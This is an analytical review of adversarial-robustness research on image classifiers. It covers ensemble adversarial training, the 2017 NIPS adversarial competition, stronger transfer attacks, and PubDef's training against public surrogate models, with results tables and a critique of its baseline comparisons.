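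A small random step moves the attacker out of the curved region. When Tramèr and colleagues used half of the perturbation bound for a random step and the other half for a gradient step, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random start produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the image.

Training weakened the single-step attack itself when examples were crafted on the trained network. Those examples caused 31.1% error on the undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. Ordinary overfitting, in which the network just learns to recognise single-step examples, would not explain why the examples were also weak against other models.

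### Crafting the examples on fixed models

The degenerate minimum exists because the same weights determine both the model's answers and the attacks it trains on. Ensemble adversarial training partly breaks this link:

1. Take one or more networks that are already trained, and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch of images, choose at random either the network in training or one of the frozen ones.
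3. Replace half of the batch with single-step adversarial examples crafted on the chosen network, keeping the correct labels.
4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.

Adversarial examples from a frozen network stay the same even if the network in training distorts its loss surface around an image, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. Ensemble adversarial training also uses examples from the network in training, whereas PubDef uses only fixed source models and crafts its examples with PGD.

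Tramèr and colleagues trained two versions of Inception v3 this way, one with two frozen networks and one with three, and one version of the larger Inception ResNet v2 with two. They held out Inception v4 and two ResNets for the test. They ran five attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on each held-out network and on all three together, which makes 20 transfer attacks. The bound was 16/256, about twice the usual one on CIFAR-10. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the worst of the 20 attacks in the last column.

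| Network and training | Clean images | Single-step attack on its own weights | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
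| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Ensemble adversarial training raised clean error by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3 and by only 0.6 for Inception ResNet v2, and it lowered the worst transferred error by more than 17 points in each case. Single-step training alone achieved over half of that reduction with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so it did help against transfer attacks, though much less than its white-box results had led people to expect.

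Adding a third frozen network to Inception v3 lowered the error on transferred attacks by only 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that separating the attacks from the model being trained matters more than their variety. That seems right for their setting, but all of their frozen networks had ordinary training, so the experiment didn't measure what a different kind of source, such as an adversarially trained network, would add.

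Ensemble adversarial training did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Multi-step attacks, and single-step attacks with a random start, were about as effective against them as against the network with single-step adversarial training.

The transfer test also did not cover multi-step attacks that transfer well. The multi-step attacks of the time overfitted to the surrogate, so the strongest attacks in the test were the FGSM ones, and attacking three surrogates at once brought no improvement. The paper's theorem about future attackers covers only those who are not too different from the ones used in training.

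### A contest between strangers

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). They argue that testing a defence with the defender's own attacks is never enough, since a new attack may work in a way the defender didn't anticipate. A competition adds attacks written by people who want the defence to fail.

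Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, of which 91 were meant to cause any wrong label and 65 a particular one. The 5,000 test images were secret. For each batch of 100 images, an attack could change each colour value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels, with the limit chosen at random, and a program had 500 seconds to process the batch. Attacks could not query the defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

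In game theory terms, this is a payoff table with 107 rows and 156 columns, and the ranking assumes an attacker who picks a column at random. After the contest, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against the attack most damaging to it, which is closer to how Sitawarin and colleagues score defences under TAPM.

The Inception ResNet v2 from Tramèr and colleagues came first of 70 in the first development round, with 95.3%, and the next defence scored 89.9%. They then released the model, and attackers could download it. In the final it served as a baseline:

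| Defence | Rank by average | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy under worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL: learned denoiser | 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| iyswim: released model with random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| Rafael Moraes: released model with random changes to the image | 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Released model alone | 56 | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The winning team trained a network to predict the attacker's perturbation and subtract it before classification. Its average accuracy was excellent, but an attacker who knew which attack submission to use could have reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Weak attacks also raised the average somewhat, since it includes the targeted attacks, which transferred poorly, and many entries much weaker than the leading ones.

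Moraes's defence had the highest worst-case accuracy of all 107 defences. Tramèr and colleagues count this in favour of ensemble adversarial training, and observe that defences which used it did better against their worst attack. I would give the method less credit. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winning defence also used it, for two of the four classifiers behind its denoisers. The released model alone kept only 1.9% accuracy, so most of Moraes's 53.6% depended on random changes made to the input before it reached the model.

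Those changes probably helped because the attackers had the model's weights but didn't know how images were processed before reaching it. The fourth-placed team measured a similar effect with a simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. Attacks crafted on four adversarially trained networks fooled a classifier combining those networks 100% of the time. Adding the filter reduced the rate to 39%. But by the end of the contest, other teams had developed smoother perturbations that fooled filtered defences 50–60% of the time.

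### What the outsiders found

The released model's 1.9% isn't a fair measure of its resistance to transfer attacks, since some of the attacks used its own weights. The winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), ran on eight networks at once, including the released model. TAPM assumes the target is not public, so it excludes attacks that use the target's weights.

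A better comparison comes from Sangxia Huang, whose attack took second place. He crafted examples on seven networks, including the released Inception ResNet v2 and another adversarially trained network, and held out the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3. With a bound of 16/255, his attack fooled the held-out models 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. The strongest transfer attack in the original paper caused 34.0% and 33.4% error on the same two models. The test images differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

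Huang improved on the original attacks by averaging gradients over randomly distorted copies of the image, which makes a multi-step attack less specific to its surrogates, and by including adversarially trained models among the surrogates. The original tests had mostly used undefended surrogates, although a check that used examples made on one ensemble-trained Inception v3 to attack the other had found no particular weakness.

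The contest still tested defences less severely than a determined attacker would. Each attack had about five seconds per image and had to work against many unknown defences, so no team had much reason to study one of them closely. Moraes's 53.6% is best read as an upper limit on how well his defence would do against an attacker who had studied it.

The contest also provides almost no evidence about how much clean accuracy the defences lost. The organisers scored them only on attacked images, and had labelled the original images with an existing classifier before checking the labels by hand, which favoured easy images. The released model classified 97.9% of the contest's unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.8% on the full ImageNet test set.

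Kurakin and colleagues saw the high averages as a sign that practical systems might achieve reasonable robustness against attackers without access to the model. This looked too hopeful within six months of the final, when *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reproduced the top three defences and several baselines. Its attack fooled them 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

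### Stronger attacks from the same surrogates

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, went further, attacking defended models using four undefended surrogates and no knowledge of the defences. They noticed that defended models rely on different parts of an image from undefended ones, so a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions transfers badly. They looked instead for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. In practice, this means blurring the gradient before each step, which adds almost no computation.

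The table shows each attack's success rate, in per cent, with a bound of 16. Every row uses the same four surrogates.

| Attack algorithm | Released ensemble-trained model | Winning denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Several steps with momentum | 32.8 | 38.6 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 45.9 | 57.7 |
| The same with blurred gradients | 78.0 | 82.6 |

Two of the four surrogates, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, have the same architectures as the frozen networks used to train the released model, and they may well have been the same public weights. With Inception ResNet v2 as the only surrogate, the strongest attack still succeeded 59.5% of the time. Training on single-step examples had therefore not protected the model from better multi-step attacks, even when they were computed on a familiar kind of surrogate.

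*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) reached a similar success rate by using the shortcuts that, in many networks, carry a signal past a block of layers unchanged. Its attack scales down the part of the gradient that flows through the blocks, so more of the gradient comes from the shortcuts. Combined with blurring and run on three surrogates, the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time against the released model and over 85% against the two Inception v3 versions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reported 82.5% to 90.0% on the same three models with only two undefended surrogates.

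In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper accepting most of this. They write that ensemble adversarial training still helps against the newer attacks, but that the best of these attacks reduces their strongest model's accuracy to 22%. By then, other researchers had made multi-step white-box adversarial training work on ImageNet, and Tramèr and colleagues say this approach supersedes theirs, even against attackers who don't have the weights. They also report that single-step training with a random start can give comparable white-box robustness if the step sizes are right and training stops early. Single-step training can therefore avoid the degenerate minimum without frozen networks.

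The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested the competition's winner, a denoiser, and an adversarially trained network against eight attacks, each crafted on several undefended surrogates or on variants of them. The denoiser's error rate ranged from 26.3% to 90.8% across the attacks, while the adversarially trained network's stayed between 41.6% and 48.6%. Because the adversarially trained network's error rate varied so little, some of its errors are probably ones it also makes on clean images.

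## How PubDef trains one model against several surrogates

Unlike ensemble adversarial training, PubDef trains on PGD examples from public networks with several different kinds of training. The whole procedure is short:

1. Collect public models for the task and sort them into source groups by training procedure.
2. Pick one source model from each group.
3. Run PGD on each source model to make altered copies of every training image, and store the copies.
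4. Train one new network on the ordinary images and the stored copies together.
5. Attack the new network from every public model. If one of them does much more damage than the source model from the same group, swap the two and repeat from step 3.

### Choosing the source models

Sitawarin and colleagues gathered 24 models for each dataset. Twelve were trained normally and came mostly from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the image-model library timm and two GitHub repositories. The other twelve came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that hosts robust models. The researchers trained five of the normal models themselves, one for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, partly because public ones were hard to find, but still counted them as public.

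A defender could sort these models by architecture, by pretraining or by data augmentation. In the experiments, the training procedure had the largest effect on the defence, so PubDef uses four groups:

- Normal models had ordinary training.
- ℓ∞-adversarial models had white-box adversarial training with an ℓ∞ bound.
- ℓ2-adversarial models had the same training with an ℓ2 bound.
- Corruption-robust models can cope with accidental damage to a picture, such as noise or blur.

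On CIFAR-10, the last three groups have four models each. RobustBench hosts no ℓ2-adversarial models for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so those datasets have only three groups, and PubDef trains on three source models instead of four. The boundaries between groups are a bit loose. For example, the corruption group for CIFAR-100 includes a network from a paper on adversarial training and another with "Linf" in its name.

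The defender first takes the model from each of the three robust groups that scores highest on that group's measure: accuracy under white-box ℓ∞ attacks, under white-box ℓ2 attacks, or on corrupted images. The fourth source can be any normal model. *Defense That Attacks*, which compared 36 convolutional and transformer networks, supports using adversarially trained models as sources.

The swap rule then corrects bad picks. For example, if the trained network keeps 90% accuracy against attacks from the chosen normal model but only 80% against attacks from another normal model, the second model replaces the first. Sitawarin and colleagues require only that the accuracy be "significantly lower" and give no threshold. They made one swap on CIFAR-100, one on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

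The rule is fair under TAPM because the defender can see every public model. But the surrogates used in the test influence which sources are chosen for training, so on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the remaining surrogates are not entirely unforeseen.

To check the heuristic, Sitawarin and colleagues also trained two sets of 30 networks on randomly chosen source models. In one set the random choice could leave out some groups, and in the other it included one model from each group. The table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent.

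| Choice of source models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, may miss a group | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| Random, one per group | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Heuristic | 88.6 | 50.8 |

Covering every group added 14 points on CIFAR-10, and picking the right member of each group added another 11, but covering every group made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. Sitawarin and colleagues explain this by noting that an unrestricted draw covers every group by chance 21% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with only 7% on CIFAR-10. But 79% of the CIFAR-100 draws should still have missed a group, so this can't be the whole explanation, and the groups probably matter less on that dataset.

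Training on more source models (8, 12 or all 24) raised adversarial accuracy by only about one point and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

### Making the training images

PGD runs for ten steps on each source model, from four random starting points per image. This gives 16 altered copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and 12 on the other two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so it needs 800,000 stored copies, and ImageNet needs more than 15 million. The usual perturbation bound is 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and, as Sitawarin (2024) notes in *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems*, 4/255 on ImageNet.

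PGD is the only attack algorithm in training, so the attacker's list there has just three or four entries.

PubDef uses random starts because the copies never change, and a network might learn to recognise one particular perturbation instead of resisting perturbations in general. At each training iteration, the defender draws one of the four versions at random. The number of versions mattered little. With a single version, adversarial accuracy fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, and with eight it rose by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. This is a little surprising, because over 200 epochs (passes through the training set), a network that trains on one attack at a time uses each of the 16 copies about 12 times, and with one version per source it would use each copy about 50 times. White-box adversarial training would generate 200 new examples per image over the same period.

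PubDef augments its training images, changing them at random so that the network can't simply memorise them, both before and after PGD. On the CIFAR datasets, both rounds pad the picture and crop it at a random position. On ImageNet, both rounds crop and resize the picture, flip it horizontally at random and vary its colours, with milder resizing in the second round. The second round also includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. PubDef uses no extra or generated images.

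The target is a convolutional network, with these settings:

| | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-50 |
| Epochs | 200 | 50 |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2 and both values of weight decay, and saw no significant effect. They found PubDef less sensitive to such choices than white-box adversarial training.

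### Weighting the attacks

Training minimises the loss from the complex game, which is the loss on clean images plus a weighted sum of the losses on attacked images. The weights $\pi_i$ represent the attacker the defender assumes. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways to set them.

The All scheme gives each attack the same weight, so on CIFAR-10 every $\pi_i$ is ¼. It assumes an attacker who picks from the list at random. The Random scheme assumes the same attacker but trains on a single randomly drawn attack at each iteration. The two schemes have the same loss when averaged over many iterations, but Random's updates are noisier and take less compute.

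Top-k assumes an attacker who can see the current weights. At each iteration, the defender measures the loss on every attack, gives the $k$ most damaging ones a weight of $1/k$ and ignores the rest. With $k = 1$ the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{i} L(\theta, x_{\text{adv},i}, y)\Big].$$

This is a min-max problem, like the one behind white-box adversarial training. White-box training seeks the maximum loss over every permitted change to the image, which the defender can only approximate by running PGD on the network in training. Top-1 takes the maximum over just three or four precomputed images, so the defender can find it exactly by computing the loss on each, but the network learns nothing about other changes.

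The formula allows a different attack for each image, but in practice Top-1 chooses one per batch. This is closer to how Sitawarin and colleagues score the defence, using one attack for the whole test set.

The last two schemes adjust the weights gradually. DynamicLoss keeps a running average $\mu_i$ of the loss under each attack and sets the weights in proportion:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mu_i + \alpha\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv},i}, y), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j}.$$

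A larger $\alpha$ makes the weight of old measurements fall faster. The assumed attacker prefers the attacks that have worked lately but still uses the others sometimes. DynamicAcc does the same with error rates. For example, the equal-weight network in the complex game had accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% under the four attacks, so its error rates were 3.7%, 9.6%, 5.4% and 4.0%. DynamicAcc would give these attacks weights of 16%, 42%, 24% and 18%.

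The published formula for DynamicAcc could mislead anyone who reimplements it, because it averages accuracy while the accompanying text refers to the error rate. Taken literally, the formula would give all four attacks weights between 24% and 26%, with the least weight on the most damaging one, which would make DynamicAcc almost the same scheme as All.

Neither dynamic scheme solves the game. At an equilibrium, the attacker puts no weight on any attack that does less damage than the best one available, but the dynamic schemes give some weight to every attack that causes errors.

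Most of these ideas come from earlier work on defending one network against several kinds of perturbation, such as changes bounded in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. According to *MultiRobustBench* (2023), in 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proposed training on the average or largest loss, and in 2020 Madaan and colleagues proposed picking an attack at random. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) matches the losses to attackers as above, with the average for an attacker who picks at random and the maximum for one who picks the best attack.

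The earlier methods craft their attacks on the network being trained, so they can also combine those attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) merges several kinds of perturbation into a single PGD attack, which can be stronger than any one of them alone. The nearest equivalent for PubDef would be to craft training examples on several source models at once.

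### How much the weighting matters

The next table gives each scheme's adversarial accuracy, in per cent, against the most damaging of 264 transfer attacks. Training included almost none of these attacks.

| Scheme | Assumed attacker | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks at random | 88.6 | 50.8 | 58.6 |
| All | Picks at random | 86.8 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Top-1 | Uses the worst attack | 87.0 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
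| Top-2 | Mixes the two worst equally | 86.1 | 51.9 | 60.6 |
| DynamicAcc | Favours attacks with high error rates | 88.9 | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| DynamicLoss | Favours attacks with high losses | 88.4 | 51.1 | 63.0 |

The best and worst schemes differ by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 5.7 on ImageNet. Even these differences probably have little to do with the game. Random and All assume the same attacker, yet Random is 1.8 points better on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points worse on ImageNet. The scores also come with no measure of variation between runs. If a more exact solution helped, Top-1 should do well because it targets the worst case most directly, but it came fourth on CIFAR-10 and last on ImageNet.

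The pattern is simpler on ImageNet, where scores rise with the number of attacks used per update. The two schemes that train on one attack per update score 57–59%, Top-2 scores 60.6%, and the three that train on every attack score 62–63%. The shorter training is a likely reason, since in 50 epochs Random uses an attack from each source only about 17 times per image.

A defender's choice of source models matters far more than the weights. On CIFAR-10, replacing the heuristic with an unrestricted random draw lowered accuracy by 26 points, and leaving out a whole source group could lower it by even more. Equal weights already gave at least 90.4% accuracy against each of the four training attacks, so there was little to gain from rebalancing. The weights would matter if resisting one attack made the network worse at resisting another.

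Research on other kinds of perturbation is divided. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that maximum and average training are likely to perform similarly, and that both do poorly when one attack is much stronger than the others. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) learns the weights by solving a min-max problem and reports that this generally beats averaging. Its adversarial training experiments used handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks crafted on the network itself. These attacks may well conflict with each other more than PubDef's stored ones do.

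As the table shows, PubDef has two published ImageNet scores because the 62.3% comes from All and the 63.0% from DynamicLoss. The published CIFAR scores, 88.6% and 50.8%, come from Random.

### What training costs

Let $T$ be the time that one epoch of white-box adversarial training takes, and $N$ the number of epochs. White-box training then takes $NT$. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate PubDef's training time, with the Random scheme, as

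$$16T + 0.2NT.$$

PubDef uses compute first to make the stored images and then to train the network. With four source models and four versions of each image per model, the defender runs ten-step PGD over the training set 16 times, and each run takes about as long as an epoch of white-box adversarial training. During training, the network processes each image twice per epoch, once clean and once altered, whereas white-box training processes it ten times or more.

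| Epochs | PubDef | White-box adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26T | 50T |
| 200 | 56T | 200T |

The defender spends the $16T$ only once, however many networks they train on the stored images. Trying all six combinations of the learning rates and weight decays above, at 200 epochs each, would take $16T + 6 \times 40T = 256T$, compared with $1{,}200T$ for white-box training. Many machines can also share the work of making the images, because no image depends on the current state of the network.

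In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues wrote that white-box adversarial training takes 5–10 times longer than PubDef. That roughly fits the training loop but leaves out the time spent making the images. In the final version, they put the difference at about a factor of two, based on the 50-epoch case.

That case combines the four sources of CIFAR-10 with the 50 epochs of ImageNet. The actual ImageNet runs had three sources, so by the same calculation Random would take $12T + 10T = 22T$. All trains on three altered copies of each image as well as the original, so it would take about $0.4T$ per epoch and $32T$ in total. All therefore needs about 45% more computation than Random for an extra 3.7 points of adversarial accuracy on ImageNet.

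The formula also assumes that a PGD step takes about as much computation on a source model as on the target, but some public robust models are much larger. The CIFAR-10 candidates include WideResNet-70-16 networks in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 group, and a step on one takes roughly five times as much computation as a step on WideResNet-34-10. If two of the four sources were that large, making the images would take about $50T$, and the total for 200 epochs would be about $90T$, still less than half the computation of white-box training.

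White-box training can also use a single attack step with a random start instead of ten steps, and Tramèr and colleagues say this version can reach comparable robustness with the right settings. It would take about $0.2T$ per epoch, the same as PubDef's training loop with the Random scheme. Because it needs no stored copies, the defender would also avoid the $16T$ needed to make PubDef's stored images.

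## Accuracy under 264 transfer attacks, compared with white-box adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues trained PubDef on only three or four PGD attacks per dataset, but tested it on 264. They ran 11 attack algorithms on each of the 24 public models, measured the defended network's accuracy under every attack, and reported the lowest figure. They scored networks trained with white-box adversarial training the same way. PubDef scored 18 to 27 points higher, although part of that lead probably comes from a flaw in the comparison.

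### The attacks

The twelve normal surrogate models for CIFAR-10 range from small convolutional networks to large transformers. They include CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which can label CIFAR-10 pictures without having trained on them. Sitawarin and colleagues tried not to pick two models with the same architecture or from the same paper.

All 11 algorithms follow the surrogate's gradient. Most of them add something to plain PGD that should make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate:

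| Algorithms | Difference from plain PGD |
|---|---|
| PGD | None |
| M-PGD, Pregradient | Momentum, so that each step partly continues the earlier ones |
| DI, TI, Admix | Gradients from altered copies of the picture (resized, shifted, or mixed with other pictures) |
| NI-SI-TI-DIM, NI-Admix-TI-DIM | Momentum and several kinds of altered copies together |
| NA | Disrupts features inside the network, not just its final output |
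| AutoPGD-CE, AutoPGD-DLR | Automatic step sizes, and in the DLR version a different loss |

NA could not run on one of the surrogates for each dataset, so the real number of attacks is 263.

Sitawarin and colleagues do not give the perturbation bound, but it was very probably the usual one for each dataset. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks CIFAR-10 networks under a bound of 8/255 and uses 4/255 in its ImageNet example. The baselines compared with PubDef come from that leaderboard.

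Taking the lowest of 264 scores assumes an attacker who knows which surrogate and algorithm work best on the target. Sitawarin and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker could find a good surrogate with a few queries. RobustBench uses a stricter rule, under which an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. In a worked example with 50 images, one version of AutoPGD reduced a network's accuracy to 54%, and running the other version on the surviving images reduced it to 52%. The difference could be larger with 24 surrogates, since different surrogates may fool the target on different images. The PubDef paper has no score under the stricter rule.

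Plain PGD was a stronger attack than most of the more elaborate algorithms, even though PubDef had trained only on PGD examples and so should have resisted PGD best. M-PGD, Admix and NI-Admix-TI-DIM were generally the strongest. The most damaging attack on ImageNet used NI-Admix-TI-DIM on an ordinary ResNet-50, the same architecture as the defended network.

One possible reason is that the elaborate algorithms were not run with their best settings. The strength of a transfer attack depends on settings such as the number of steps, and the paper doesn't list these for the test attacks. NA also requires choosing which layer to disrupt. Its designers wrote it for networks like ResNet, so for other architectures Sitawarin and colleagues chose a layer about a quarter of the way through. NA was the weakest algorithm on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but the strongest on CIFAR-10. An attacker who tried several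 layers would do at least as well, so PubDef's CIFAR-10 score could be somewhat too high.

### The scores

The white-box baseline on each dataset is a published network with the same architecture as PubDef's. The table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White-box adversarial training | 68.8 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
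| PubDef | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |

PubDef's clean accuracy was also higher than the baseline's on all three datasets.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried six weighting schemes and chose among them using the same 264 attacks that produced the final scores, which favours PubDef slightly. Even with the worst scheme on each dataset, PubDef would lead by 17.3 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 21.1 on ImageNet.

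### Baselines on the attacker's list

A more serious problem is that two of the three baselines appear to be among the attacker's surrogates. The CIFAR-100 baseline comes from a 2022 paper by Addepalli and colleagues on data augmentation for adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 surrogates include a network from that paper with the same architecture as the baseline, Addepalli2022Efficient_WRN_34_10. (This is the adversarially trained network that is oddly listed in the corruption-robust group.) The ImageNet baseline comes from a 2020 paper by Salman and colleagues, and the ImageNet surrogates include their ResNet-50, Salman2020Do_R50. The CIFAR-10 baseline is not among the CIFAR-10 surrogates.

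If Sitawarin and colleagues ran every attack on every defence, 11 of the attacks on each of these two baselines used the baseline's own weights. Each baseline's lowest score would then almost certainly come from a white-box attack. No attack in the comparison used PubDef's own weights, because they were not on the list. The white-box attacks would be strong because they would include the two AutoPGD algorithms, which alone make up a lower-compute version of the standard RobustBench test.

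The paper does not mention excluding the baselines from the attacker's list, which suggests that they stayed in. Two further results support this inference.

The first is the 0.0% score for undefended networks on all three datasets. Transfer attacks rarely succeed on every image. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GRA, an algorithm designed for transfer, failed on some images even with four times the usual ImageNet bound. A score of zero looks much more like one from a white-box attack, so the undefended networks may have been on the list too.

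The other result comes from TRS, a defence that combines several networks. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their own TRS ensembles with adversarial training, so these ensembles cannot have been among the public surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the TRS ensemble scored 66.7%, about two points below the white-box baseline. On CIFAR-100, it scored 39.1%, more than six points above the baseline, even though its clean accuracy was about five points lower. We would expect this reversal if the attacks on the baseline included ones generated from its own weights on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

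How much this matters depends on where the operator gets the robust network. If they download it from RobustBench, an attacker can download the same file, and the white-box score applies. If they train a network with the same method and keep the weights secret, the attacker has only surrogates, so the network should do better than the table suggests.

Even then, the baseline could not beat PubDef on two of the datasets. A network's accuracy under the best attack cannot exceed its clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the images unchanged. On ImageNet, the baseline's clean accuracy is 63.0%, the same as PubDef's accuracy under attack, so a private copy of the baseline could only tie with PubDef, and only if no transfer attack reduced its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's 88.6% under attack is higher than the baseline's 85.3% on clean images.

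On CIFAR-100, the baseline's clean accuracy is 68.8%, far above PubDef's 50.8% under attack, so this argument doesn't help. We can make a rough estimate instead. The CIFAR-10 baseline loses 27.3 points under RobustBench's white-box attacks and 16.5 points under the worst of the 264 transfer attacks, or about 60% as much. The ratio was similar, at 56%, in the older experiment by Mądry and colleagues, where white-box PGD lowered the network's accuracy by 41.5 points and PGD on an independently trained copy lowered it by 23.1.

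If transfer attacks also do 60% of the white-box damage on the other two datasets, and the published baseline scores there are white-box scores, private copies of both baselines would score about 47%. PubDef's lead would fall from 27 points to 16 on ImageNet, and from 18 points to about 4 on CIFAR-100. The 60% could easily be wrong for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. But the estimate shows that the published 18-point lead is weak evidence for a large advantage on CIFAR-100.

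### Larger networks and more data

For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues describe the baseline as the most robust RobustBench network with PubDef's architecture, but Croce and colleagues list a more robust one that was trained on extra images. PubDef used no extra images, so it is reasonable to leave this network out when comparing training methods. But an operator who wants the most robust classifier available has more options. The table shows some of them, with CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

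| Network with white-box adversarial training | Clean accuracy | White-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, the baseline | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10 with extra images | 91.5 | 62.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |

The WideResNet-70-16 was already available to Sitawarin and colleagues, who used it as a surrogate. It is more accurate when the attacker has its weights (70.7%) than the baseline is when the attacker has only surrogates (68.8%). By the 60% rule, a private copy would be about 80% accurate against transfer attacks, and a private copy of the WideResNet-94-16 about 82%.

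These estimates are also rough, but they suggest that PubDef's 20-point lead over the best earlier defence holds only among networks of its size trained without extra data. Its lead over the best white-box training may be 7 to 9 points. PubDef might also improve with a larger network and more images, which Sitawarin and colleagues did not try. Its main advantage over these networks is that it reaches its accuracy with a much smaller model and less training, but it loses all protection if its weights leak.

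### Defences that combine several networks

Sitawarin and colleagues also compared PubDef with two defences designed specifically for transfer attacks, since white-box adversarial training is not. Both replace the single classifier with an ensemble whose members should have different weaknesses.

DVERGE trains each network in the ensemble on adversarial examples crafted on the others. An additional loss term pushes the networks to rely on different internal features, so a change that fools one is less likely to fool the rest.

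TRS drops this term and penalises similarity between the gradients of each pair of networks. It also penalises large gradients, which makes the loss less steep around each image.

TRS therefore targets both factors in the formula of Demontis and colleagues, where the damage from a transfer attack is proportional to $\|g\|_2 \cos\varphi$. But $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients of the target and the surrogate, while TRS increases the angles between the gradients of its own ensemble members. Two networks can have very different gradients while one network's gradients are still closely aligned with those of a public model.

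Sitawarin and colleagues built a variant, Frozen TRS, to address this. It trains a single network and penalises similarity between the network's gradients and those of public models, whose weights stay fixed. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with and without white-box adversarial training.

| Defence | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
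| TRS | 30.1 | 66.7 |
| DVERGE | 33.4 | 59.6 |
| Frozen TRS | 49.9 | not tested |

Aiming TRS at the public models (Frozen TRS) raised its score by almost 20 points, but it was still nearly 39 points below PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that changing the gradients is an indirect way to resist transfer attacks, and that training on the attacks themselves is simpler and works better. Early ImageNet work by Liu, Chen and colleagues fits this explanation, because adversarial examples transferred between their models even when the gradients were almost perpendicular. A penalty on the gradient at the original image does little about harmful regions some distance away, where PGD examples lie. PubDef trains on those examples directly.

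Adding ordinary adversarial training roughly doubled both ensemble scores in the table, but both stayed below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained network. On this evidence, an operator gains nothing on CIFAR-10 by running several networks.

The comparison is less informative about the other datasets. DVERGE with adversarial training reached only 6.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that it was designed for CIFAR-10 and is difficult to train on other datasets, so its 2.1% score under attack reflects failed training more than weak robustness. They lacked the computing power to train either ensemble on ImageNet. TRS was the strongest competitor on CIFAR-100, so PubDef's lead over the best alternative there was 11.7 points, not 18.

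### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker can also look for a change that fools several surrogates together, as the winning attack in the 2017 competition did.

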